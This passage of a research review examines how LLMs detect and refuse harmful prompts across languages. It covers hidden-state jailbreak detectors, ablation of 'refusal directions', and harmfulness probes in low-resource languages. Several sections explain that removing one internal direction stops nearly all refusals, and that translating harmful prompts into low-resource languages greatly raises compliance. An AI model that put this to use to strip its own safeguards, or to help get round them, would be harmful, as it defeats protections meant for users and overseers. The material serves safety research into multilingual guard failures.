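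The separation between goal and framing is far from complete. In Llama-3-8B, differences in goal explain 37% of the variation in goal vectors, but they also explain 18% of the variation in framing vectors, almost as much as differences in framing do (22%). Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap because not every goal fits every framing.

FrameShield, the detector built on ReDAct, flags prompts with unusual framings. It takes the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts and finds the directions that account for 80% of their variation. A new prompt's score is how much of its rescaled framing vector lies outside those directions. The threshold is the 95th percentile of harmless prompts' scores, so FrameShield should flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

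One version of FrameShield uses the chat model's last layer. The other picks the layer in the second half of the model that best separates harmful from harmless examples. Across eight models, the second version was 74% to 94% accurate, while JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads hidden states, scored 59% to 75%. The gain was largest in Qwen2.5-7B (94% against 66%) and almost zero in Llama-3-8B (76% against 75%). FrameShield's harmless reference prompts come from the same collection as its test prompts, so the detector might raise more false alarms on the framings that real users choose.

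In a second comparison, on the original jailbreaks, last-layer FrameShield with Llama-3-8B reached 96% accuracy and Llama Guard reached 60%. Llama Guard's F1 of 75% is consistent with a test set containing only attacks, of which it caught 60%. On such a set, FrameShield's 96% accuracy would produce an F1 of 98%, but its reported F1 is 86%, so the two results may come from different mixes of prompts.

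Farzam and colleagues' main experiments don't test transfer between languages. FrameShield might flag a harmless Swahili question because its reference prompts are in English and language is part of how a request is presented. It might also miss a directly worded harmful request in Swahili, since the request has no suspicious framing.

The training method could be adapted to multilingual jailbreak detection by using pairs of prompts with the same goal in different languages. Training on these pairs would make the goal vector insensitive to language, and a classifier could then check that vector for signs of harm. This would need a third factor besides goal and framing, and the researchers leave such extensions to future work.

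### Access and cost

OmniGuard's classifier took 0.04 seconds to process AdvBench's 520 prompts, while DuoGuard took 4.85 seconds, Llama Guard 3 took 87 and PolyGuard took 410. OmniGuard's time excludes computing the hidden states, which is fair if the service already uses Llama-3.3-70B to answer its users. A service that used another chat model would first have to run each prompt through 57 layers of Llama. Those layers use roughly 50 billion parameters per token, compared with 7 billion for PolyGuard.

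| | Classifier on hidden states | Separate guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The chat model's hidden states | Only the text |
| Extra computation per prompt | Almost none if the chat model is already running | A full pass through another model |
| Moving to a new chat model | Choose a layer and train again | Use the same guard |
| Earliest point of detection | After the chat model has processed the prompt | Before the prompt reaches the chat model |
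| Limit on understanding | The chat model's grasp of the language | The guard's grasp of the language |

Retraining can take little compute. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained classifiers with 12.6 million parameters on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and reached F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks, though it didn't test them on other models. The last layer would be risky for multilingual use, since that is where prompts group by language again and where OmniGuard was least accurate. ReDAct takes more compute to train, about four hours per layer of Llama-3-8B on one high-end graphics processor. Trying all 16 layers in the second half of the model would take about 64 hours, and a new chat model would require repeating the process.

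A small classifier is also quick to update. Verma and colleagues tested an English-trained version of OmniGuard on harmful requests hidden in computer code. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 100% after fewer than five examples. But the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from a collection of online comments, so the classifier may have learned to tell the two sources apart.

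An operator with access to the chat model could use both a guard model and a classifier on the chat model's hidden states. A guard model with different training data may catch a Swahili prompt that the classifier misses because the hidden states capture only part of the prompt's meaning. Verma and colleagues score the detectors on every prompt in each benchmark, not only on those that Llama would have answered harmfully, so we can't tell from their results which detector would prevent more harm.

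## Does one internal direction control refusal in every language?

To test whether the signs of harm in a model's hidden states affect refusal, researchers change those states and check whether the model's answers change. In several open models, removing a single direction taken from English prompts stops nearly all refusals in a dozen other languages. The English direction even works in Bashkir and Tajik, where the one model tested rarely refuses. But directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik prompts work poorly or not at all.

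### Removing and adding a direction

Researchers start with the same difference of means that gives a harmfulness direction. They run the model with that direction removed from its hidden states or added to them, and measure the compliance rate, the share of prompts the model doesn't refuse. If removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, the direction controls refusal rather than merely correlating with it.

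Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran this test in English on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In every model, they found a single direction that passed both parts of the test. Adding the direction made a Gemma model refuse to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The difference of means gives a candidate direction at every layer, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one with the strongest effect on refusals and little effect on anything else.

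"Single" means that one direction is enough, even if others also work. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but pushing along any of them led to the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, October 2026) retested the claim on two small models. One direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training, and several directions worked about equally well. When the researchers instead told the models to refuse every request, even five directions together didn't reliably control the refusals.

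### Transfer across fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, a separate team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), repeated the test in 14 languages. They used Google Translate to turn the English prompts into 13 other languages, from German and Japanese to Yoruba, and called the result PolyRefuse. It has 572 harmful test prompts per language. They tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi families, and the guard model WildGuard judged the answers after translation back into English. Aziz and colleagues have since extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages.

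Removing the English refusal direction substantially raised compliance with harmful prompts in every language and model tested. In Yoruba, for example, Gemma-2-9B's compliance rose from 57% to 87%. Wang and colleagues then took directions from German, Chinese and Thai and removed each separately from three models. Compliance in the other languages rose to around 90% or more.

General damage to the models doesn't explain the drop in refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the English direction cut refusals from 99% to 2% but lowered the model's MMLU exam score only from 68.5% to 68.0%. Removing two other candidate directions, one at a time, left refusals at 100% and 55% and did more harm to the model's general abilities.

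Adding the English direction had the opposite effect, reducing Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. These tests used only harmful prompts, so they can't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless ones, as it does in English.

The direction taken from Yoruba was an exception. Removing it had little effect on refusal in other languages in Llama and Qwen, which rarely refuse in Yoruba. It had more effect in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba.

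### Why refusals can fail along a shared direction

According to Wang and colleagues, the transfer happens because the directions they extracted from different languages are nearly parallel, so removing one removes most of the others. Despite this similarity, Llama refuses 98% of harmful prompts in English and only 17% in Yoruba.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Each prompt gets a score for how far its hidden state lies along the refusal direction, and the model refuses when the score is above 4. The table shows what happens to an average prompt of each type.

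| Change to the hidden states | English, harmful | English, harmless | Yoruba, harmful | Yoruba, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, refuses | 2, answers | 3.5, answers | 2.5, answers |
| Direction removed | 0, answers | 0, answers | 0, answers | 0, answers |
| 4 added | 10, refuses | 6, refuses | 7.5, refuses | 6.5, refuses |
| 1 added | 7, refuses | 3, answers | 4.5, refuses | 3.5, answers |

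Harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones in both languages, so the two directions are parallel. But the average difference is 4 in English and only 1 in Yoruba, and the average harmful Yoruba prompt scores below the threshold of 4. Adding 1 to the Yoruba scores corrects the averages, but individual prompts vary, and the averages are so close together that many harmful Yoruba prompts would still score below 4 and many harmless ones above it.

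Wang and colleagues argue that real models have this problem. They measured the separation between harmful and harmless prompts with the silhouette score.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: compliance | Llama: silhouette | Qwen2.5-7B: compliance | Qwen: silhouette | Gemma-2-9B: compliance | Gemma: silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
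| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

English has the best separation in all three models. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has better separation than German, even though both models comply far more often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact group, which increases the measured separation. They may be right, but then separation doesn't predict where refusals will fail. Alternatively, translation into Yoruba may lower the scores of harmful and harmless prompts alike, so that harmful ones fall below the threshold.

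Wang and colleagues' evidence from individual prompts is stronger. Harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the refused ones and the harmless ones. When they shifted the answered prompts towards the refused ones in six languages, which did not include Yoruba, the models refused at least 75% of the shifted prompts in every case.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so the weak transfer there could have been peculiar to Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia; and Tajik, which is closely related to Persian. Ivanova works in the same Munich research group as several of PolyRefuse's creators and followed their method, using Qwen2.5-14B.

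Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. But only about 16% of the Belarusian prompts got a harmful answer.

Such high starting rates make the results of removal hard to read. If compliance in Tajik is 92% after a direction is gone, the direction may look powerful, but the rate was already 92%. Ivanova therefore divides the rise in compliance by the largest rise that was possible:

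$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

A value of 1 means that removing the direction ended all refusals, and 0 means that it changed nothing. Removing the English direction raised Belarusian compliance from 0.24 to 0.99, so

$$\Delta = \frac{0.99 - 0.24}{1 - 0.24} = \frac{0.75}{0.76} \approx 0.99$$

In Tajik, the same direction raised compliance by only 7 points, from 92.0% to 99.1%. But the model had initially refused only 8% of the prompts, so the normalised effect is 0.89, nearly as large as in Belarusian.

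The next table gives compliance after removal, with the normalised effect in brackets. It uses less rounded rates, which bring the effect of the English direction on Belarusian to 1.00.

| Source of the direction | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
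| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

Ivanova concludes that directions from English and Belarusian transfer broadly, while those from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably change refusals in any language. The table supports most of this, with two exceptions. Removing the Tajik direction ended 63% of refusals in Belarusian, a large effect. And removing the Belarusian direction may have had no effect in Bashkir, because the 95% confidence interval for compliance after removal (86.9% to 92.1%) includes the starting rate.

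The −1.30 looks dramatic partly because of the formula, which caps the normalised effect at 1 but lets it fall to about −7.3 when the starting rate is 87.9%. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse about 90 more of the 572 Bashkir prompts, so the direction affects the model's answers, but in the opposite way from a refusal direction. The normalised effects in Bashkir and Tajik also depend on few prompts, because the model had refused only about 69 in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik.

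How well a refusal direction transfers depends on the source language, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than universality. Directions taken from languages in which a model usually refuses transfer widely, even to languages in which it rarely refuses, but directions from languages in which it mostly fails to refuse transfer weakly or not at all. The 2025 results also fit this pattern. Korean worked as a source even though Llama complied with 29% of harmful Korean prompts. Yoruba worked somewhat in Gemma, which complied with 57% of harmful Yoruba prompts, and poorly in Qwen and Llama, which complied with 74% and 83%. Neither study tested a source language with a compliance rate between about 30% and 55%, so it is unclear whether transfer weakens gradually as compliance rises or drops sharply at some point.

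The English direction ended 81% of the Bashkir refusals and 89% of the Tajik ones, so those refusals evidently depend on much the same direction, despite the poor transfer from Bashkir. That poor transfer may arise because the direction is hard to estimate in such languages. Wang and colleagues discard harmful prompts that the model isn't inclined to refuse, which would leave few to average for a model that refuses 8% of Tajik prompts. The choice of layer may also contribute. Ivanova compared the languages at layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25.

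Translation errors could explain part of this pattern. If a harmful prompt loses its meaning in Bashkir, it should no longer trigger a refusal, and including it makes the estimated direction less accurate. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of the three added languages, checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. The results are good evidence that not every language yields a usable direction, but one model and three added languages are too few to establish a general rule for low-resource languages.

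### Control over refusal and recognition of harm

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that an internal direction can track refusal without reliably producing it. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and major Indian languages, and computed one direction from the difference between refused and answered prompts. It tracked refusals well, but pushing along it produced a refusal in at most one of five trials. They also computed a harmfulness direction from the prompts alone. Pushing along this direction made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts in Indian languages that it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction.

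Five trials are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the contrast is a reason for caution about purely geometric evidence. Two languages can have nearly parallel directions without either direction controlling refusals. The same caution applies to Oppong and colleagues' measurements of how much of the English direction remains in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

Intervention can show that a direction controls refusals, but as the yoga refusal illustrates, it cannot show that the model recognises harm. Zhao and colleagues distinguished the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction by adding a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. For a harmless request, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction made negative replies more likely,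 regardless of their meaning.

The claim that models separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English may depend on which tokens are measured. Zhao and colleagues found the clearest signs of harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, and signs of refusal at the end of the formatting tokens that follow it. At that later point, harmful prompts that the model goes on to answer look like harmless ones. Wang and colleagues measured separation among these later tokens, and they acknowledge that their analysis covers a stage after the model identifies harm. Poor separation there may mean only that the model isn't about to refuse, even if it detected the harm a few tokens earlier.

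A better test of recognition also applies the direction to harmless prompts in the same language and counts how many the model refuses. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, added an English direction to Qwen2.5-7B. At the strongest setting, refusals of harmful Hausa prompts rose from 4% to 55%, but the model also refused 50% of harmless ones. In Igala, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 2% to 51%, with only 6% of harmless prompts refused. The model's refusals therefore hardly distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in Hausa, but distinguished them fairly well in Igala.

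Faruna's figures may be unreliable. In models of this size, most of the apparent refusals checked by hand were statements that the model was unsure of the language. Faruna also reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused only 11% of harmful Arabic prompts before any change, while Wang and colleagues report 84%. The prompts differ, but a gap that large suggests that Faruna's method missed many Arabic refusals.

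Kompella and Mahajan repeated the comparison with harmless prompts closely matched to the harmful ones. The same push that made Sarvam refuse 65% of the harmful prompts made it refuse only 4% of the harmless ones, so the model must already have represented the two sets differently, even though it had answered all of them before the push.

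## Do models fail to recognise harm in low-resource languages, or fail to act on it?

Qwen2.5-7B refuses 89.5% of one set of harmful prompts in English but 4.4% of the same set in Amharic. The model may not recognise that the Amharic prompts are harmful, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. The answers look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case the model has to learn to recognise harm in Amharic, while in the second it may only need an adjustment to when it refuses.

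Three papers from 2026 looked for the explanation in hidden states and reached different conclusions. In June, Aziz and colleagues concluded that models often recognise the harm but fail to act on it. In August, Oppong and colleagues reported that harmful prompts in four African languages barely register along the safety direction that models use in English. In September, Balani and Panda argued in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that the evidence for recognition came from tests that were too easy. All three teams tested Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili and Amharic, which allows a direct comparison:

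| Measurement on Qwen2.5-7B | English | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (Aziz and colleagues) | 89.5% | 22.9% | 4.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused (Aziz and colleagues) | 0.4% | 9.0% | 5.4% |
| English safety signal retained (Oppong and colleagues) | 100% | −1.1% | −1.2% |
| AUROC with easy negatives (Balani and Panda) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| AUROC with hard negatives (Balani and Panda) | 0.997 | 0.786 | 0.561 |

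The AUROC of 0.977 alone would suggest that Qwen recognises harm in Amharic almost perfectly, while the −1.2% alone would suggest that it doesn't recognise harm in Amharic at all.

### A signal that falls below the threshold

Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused an average of 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource languages. In the low-resource languages, Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful prompts, Llama 32.5% and Qwen 28.8%. The models refused an average of only 9.9% of harmless prompts in those languages.

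Aziz and colleagues then computed one harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages and scored prompts in the other languages along it. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, even where the models almost never refused. Qwen refused so few harmful Amharic prompts that its AUROC in Amharic mostly describes prompts it didn't refuse. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

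An invented example shows how much a shift like this can matter. Suppose that in some low-resource language, harmful prompts score 1.5 on average and harmless ones −1.5, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7. If the model refuses anything above 2, a threshold that suits English, it refuses only 24% of the harmful prompts. With a threshold of 0, it would refuse 98% of them and only 2% of the harmless ones. The AUROC is 0.999 in both cases because it does not depend on the threshold. On this account, the model has nearly all the information it needs to recognise harm, but often fails to act on it because the threshold is too high for this language.

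The remedy that Aziz and colleagues tested does more than reset a threshold, which is how Balani and Panda describe it. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on hidden states from the high-resource languages, using ten directions instead of one, and then calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. Their method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's hidden states when the classifier labels a prompt harmful, and removes it when the label is harmless.

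| Average over three models and six low-resource languages | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.9% |
| Classifier trained on high-resource languages only | 54.5% | 10.1% |
| With 64 examples in the target language | 67.2% | 12.7% |

The full method recovered about half of the 44-point gap between high- and low-resource languages. Without the target-language examples, the method helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse. The difference between Llama's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts fell from 26.6 points to 19.0 without the examples, but rose to 41.5 with them.

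Gemma and Qwen failed for different reasons on the prompts they still didn't refuse. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly judged 94% of these prompts harmless, so better calibration might fix most of the remaining cases. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model didn't refuse even with the direction added. In Amharic, the most extreme case, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but more than half of all the harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused.

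Qwen may be unable to write a refusal in Amharic, so this result may be weaker evidence of a failure to act than it appears. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had instructions to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language answers as non-refusals unless they clearly declined. Native speakers on Oppong and colleagues' team found severe corruption of the Amharic script in Qwen2.5's answers. If much of Qwen's Amharic output is unreadable, we can infer little from the 4.4% about whether the model chose to help.

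### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Aziz and colleagues took all their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so they are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. The researchers also tested their classifiers on harmful prompts from MultiJail and IndoSafety. IndoSafety covers Indonesian and related languages and includes risks specific to Indonesia. The best Gemma classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts) of 93% on MultiJail and 90% on IndoSafety, but the harmless half of both tests still consisted of everyday instructions.

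With such negatives, a classifier can rely on subject, phrasing or even length. Balani and Panda found that a prompt's token count alone separated harmful prompts in AdvBench from Alpaca instructions with an AUROC of 0.688. This problem may also affect the IndoSafety results. The classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots, which Aziz and colleagues describe as less directly worded than many requests about weapons or crime.

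*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) makes such shortcuts less useful. It contains 250 safe English questions that use alarming words, such as how to kill weeds or build a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 clearly unsafe questions made by slightly editing safe ones. "Kill" can therefore appear in both sets, and whether the question is safe depends on whether the target is a person or a Python process.

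Balani and Panda compared these prompts with the easy combination of AdvBench and Alpaca. They machine-translated 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts of each type into nine languages. For each type, they trained a probe on the English hidden states and tested it on the translations. The table shows how much lower the AUROC was with hard negatives. A back-translation score of 100 means a perfect match with the original.

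| Language | Resource level | Back-translation score | Fall in AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B | Fall in AUROC, Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | High | 72.8 | 0.007 | −0.005 |
| Spanish | High | 76.6 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Mandarin | High | 62.4 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Vietnamese | Medium | 67.6 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Arabic | Medium | 67.7 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Hindi | Medium | 72.0 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| Telugu | Low | 68.6 | 0.208 | 0.173 |
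| Swahili | Low | 61.9 | 0.204 | 0.216 |
| Amharic | Low | 55.5 | 0.416 | 0.365 |

AUROC fell by an average of 0.276 for Qwen and 0.251 for Aya in the three low-resource languages. Qwen's AUROC in Amharic was 0.561, statistically indistinguishable from chance. In Swahili and Telugu it was about 0.79, so harmful and harmless prompts were still partly distinguishable.

Lowering the threshold also flags more hard negatives, which limits how much it can help. If the invented language also has hard negatives that score 0.7 on average, with the same spread, the AUROC between them and the harmful prompts is 0.79, about the same as Qwen's in Swahili and Telugu.

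| Threshold | Harmful prompts refused | Everyday harmless prompts refused | Hard negatives refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 0% | 3% |
| 1.1 | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| 0 | 98% | 2% | 84% |

A threshold of 0 performs very well in tests that use only everyday prompts, but it would make the model refuse most harmless questions about sensitive subjects. No other threshold keeps both wrongful refusals and missed harmful prompts low. Aziz and colleagues' remedy raised refusals of harmless prompts by only 2.8 points, but they tested this only on everyday instructions.

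### How well does the hard-negative result hold up?

Balani and Panda appear to mislabel the harmful prompts they take from XSTest. They describe these 200 prompts as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", but the 200 contrast prompts in Röttger and colleagues' XSTest are unsafe. The mistake is probably only in the wording, because the class sizes match the correct labels, with 200 unsafe prompts as the harmful class and 250 safe ones as the harmless class. Their code would show which labels they used.

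A more serious problem is that the probe was trained on the English originals of the prompts it was later tested on in translation. A probe with 3,584 weights can nearly memorise 450 labels. If the French version of a question is close to the English original in hidden-state space, the probe will label it correctly even if it has learned nothing general about harm. The near-perfect French result may therefore partly reflect close alignment between individual sentences and their translations. The drop in Swahili may mean that translations are further from their originals, not that the model is worse at recognising harm in Swahili. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to test the probe on prompts whose English versions were not in its training data.

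Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, held out whole types of XSTest prompt together with their unsafe counterparts. In four base models, the AUROC in English was 0.878 to 0.931. Balani and Panda reported 0.997 for Qwen in English, but their test didn't hold out whole types. The two studies also used different models and different methods of reading hidden states, but some of the apparent English advantage probably comes from familiar prompt types.

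Translation errors also matter more in XSTest than in AdvBench, because a single word can determine whether a question is safe. If a translator uses the word for the snake in a question about a Python process, the meaning of the harmless question changes, but most of the sentence still matches after back-translation. Even a correct translation can change how difficult a question is. "Coke" is ambiguous in English, but a language with separate words for the drink and the drug removes the ambiguity.

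Balani and Panda offer some evidence that translation quality isn't the whole explanation. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese have nearly equal back-translation scores, but Qwen's AUROC fell five times as much in Telugu as in Arabic. Generally poor translation is therefore unlikely to have caused the Telugu result, though the score can't show whether the words that make a prompt harmful were translated correctly.

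The low AUROC in Amharic may also partly reflect Qwen's failure to refuse. Balani and Panda describe their probe as detecting harmfulness rather than refusal, but they took the hidden state from the last token after the chat model's formatting. Zhao and colleagues found that harmful prompts a model goes on to answer look harmless at that position.

### Token splitting and resource level

Balani and Panda also measured how many tokens each model uses per English word. In Qwen, this ranged from 1.07 for Mandarin to 8.19 for Telugu. The AUROC tended to fall more in languages that needed more tokens, with a correlation of 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya. Balani and Panda suggest that splitting a word into many tokens may weaken the signal of harm by the end of the prompt. Hindi is an exception. Qwen uses about as many tokens per English word in Hindi (5.34) as in Amharic (5.16), but the AUROC fell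 only a sixth as much in Hindi.

Resource level predicts the fall after controlling for translation quality, with a partial correlation of 0.695 in Qwen and 0.709 in Aya. Also controlling for token splitting reduced these correlations to 0.280 and 0.419, and they were no longer statistically significant. Token splitting was not significant either after controlling for resource level.

The published p-values are somewhat too low because they don't account for the control variables. With nine languages and one control, the correct p-values for resource level are about 0.056 for Qwen, which misses the usual cutoff of 0.05, and 0.049 for Aya. With two controls, a correlation would have to exceed 0.75 to be significant. The data therefore can't show whether low-resource languages do worse because the models were trained on little text in them, because the models' tokenizers split that text finely,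 or both. Whatever the cause, the falls in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic are large in both models.

### The same weakness in English

Probes for harmful requests also have trouble with harmless prompts in English. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca for five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The main test had 70 pairs of English requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, one might ask for help spreading malware and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation.

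The probes' AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the original type of data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the matched pairs. (Balani and Panda cite lower figures for this work, 0.590 to 0.690.) At thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of harmful prompts in the original data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. With new thresholds chosen on other matched pairs, the error rate averaged across the two classes was still 23% to 33%. A better threshold is therefore not enough, even in English, which the model understands best.

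Surprisingly, the same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe questions, even though these contain many alarming words. They are short questions, however, while AdvBench's prompts are commands. How hard a safe prompt is to classify therefore depends on the harmful prompts it is compared with. XSTest's safe questions are easy to tell from AdvBench's prompts, although they are hard to tell from XSTest's own unsafe questions. A multilingual test that translated only the safe half of XSTest and kept AdvBench as the harmful half could still be easy.

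By contrast, the probes Tsatsos trained on XSTest dealt fairly well with new types of XSTest prompt but did worse on OR-Bench, a separate collection. They caught 59% to 81% of its harmful prompts, but also flagged 29% to 42% of its harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of everyday instructions. When Tsatsos instead set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. A threshold can therefore fail when the dataset changes, as well as when the language changes. Aziz and colleagues took their main calibration examples from the same collection as their main test, so those results don't show how well the thresholds would work on other prompts in the same language.

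The hidden states may still contain information about harm. Schwarz trained classifiers on the hidden states of matched pairs, and they reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs in the three models tested. A probe trained on easy data had found a direction that mixes harm with subject and style, although a better one was available. But even carefully matched pairs contain cues in their wording, since a classifier that saw only the words of the requests also reached about 0.955. Adding hidden states to the words brought no measurable improvement.

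### Little of the English signal in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues measured geometry instead of classification accuracy. Their dataset, LoDNA, starts from Do-Not-Answer, a set of English questions that a model shouldn't answer. They machine-translated the questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers then corrected the translations and wrote localised versions.

The researchers computed the difference of means between harmful and safe prompts in each language and compared it with the one in English. With $r^{en}$ for the English difference and $r^{\ell}$ for the difference in language $\ell$, the share of the English signal that remains is

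$$\text{retained component} = \frac{(r^{en})^{\top} r^{\ell}}{(r^{en})^{\top} r^{en}} \times 100\%$$

If harmful and safe prompts are 10 units apart along the English direction in English and 1 unit apart in Twi, Twi retains 10%. A negative value means the average harmful prompt scores below the average safe one. The table gives the results for the literal translations at layer 16.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
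|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Cultural rewriting changed the retained share by about 3 percentage points at most, so local phrasing doesn't explain the low values.

A classifier could still work when the retained share is small. A gap of 1 unit is enough to separate two groups if the prompts within each group differ by only a fraction of a unit. But the negative values conflict with Aziz and colleagues' results. They found that harmful Swahili and Amharic prompts generally scored above harmless ones in Qwen at layer 15, next to the layer that Oppong and colleagues used. The directions differ slightly because one team used ten languages and the other used only English, but the choice of safe prompts is a more likely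 cause of the conflict.

Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless prompts into every language, whereas Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from a different dataset for almost every language. Their Twi examples come from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, the Amharic ones from an Amharic instruction dataset, and the English ones from a prompt-safety dataset. The difference between their harmful and safe averages therefore includes differences in subject, length and style, which vary from language to language.

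Such differences could produce a low retained share even if the model represented harm identically in every language. Suppose each language's difference vector combines the same harm component, 1 unit long, with a dataset component 3 units long. If the English and Twi dataset components point in unrelated directions, only the harm component contributes to the overlap between the two vectors. The retained share is then $1^2/(1^2+3^2)$, or 10%. These lengths are invented, but the example shows that a low published percentage could result from either a loss of the harm signal or a mismatch between datasets.

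The choice of safe prompts also affects the finding that literal and localised prompts are closely aligned within each language. The cosine similarity of their difference vectors was 0.95 to 0.996, which Oppong and colleagues take as a sign that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't route them to their safety mechanisms. However, both vectors are calculated by subtracting the same safe average. If the literal prompts averaged (10, 1), the localised ones (10, −1) and the safe ones (0, 0), the similarity would be 0.98, mostly because both harmful groups are far from the safe group. If the safe prompts instead averaged (9, 0), the difference vectors would be (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the similarity would be 0.

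The evidence from the models' answers is also mixed. Oppong and colleagues cite a Swahili answer from Mistral as proof that the model understood a harmful request and complied. But in a note below the example in their appendix, they write that Mistral failed to understand the literal version and had only a limited understanding of the localised one.

They also calculated the probability that the models would produce standard refusal phrases, which averaged about 1% and was 0.2% in Swahili. This probability is a poor estimate of how often the models refuse, because it misses refusals worded differently. Aziz and colleagues' judge counted far more refusals in Swahili, though they used different prompts.

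Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that token splitting may distort the geometry, especially in Amharic. Their results are a good reason not to assume that one English direction works in every language, but they don't show that the models fail to recognise harm. A model could also recognise harm but represent it along a different direction in each language.

### Which findings are compatible?

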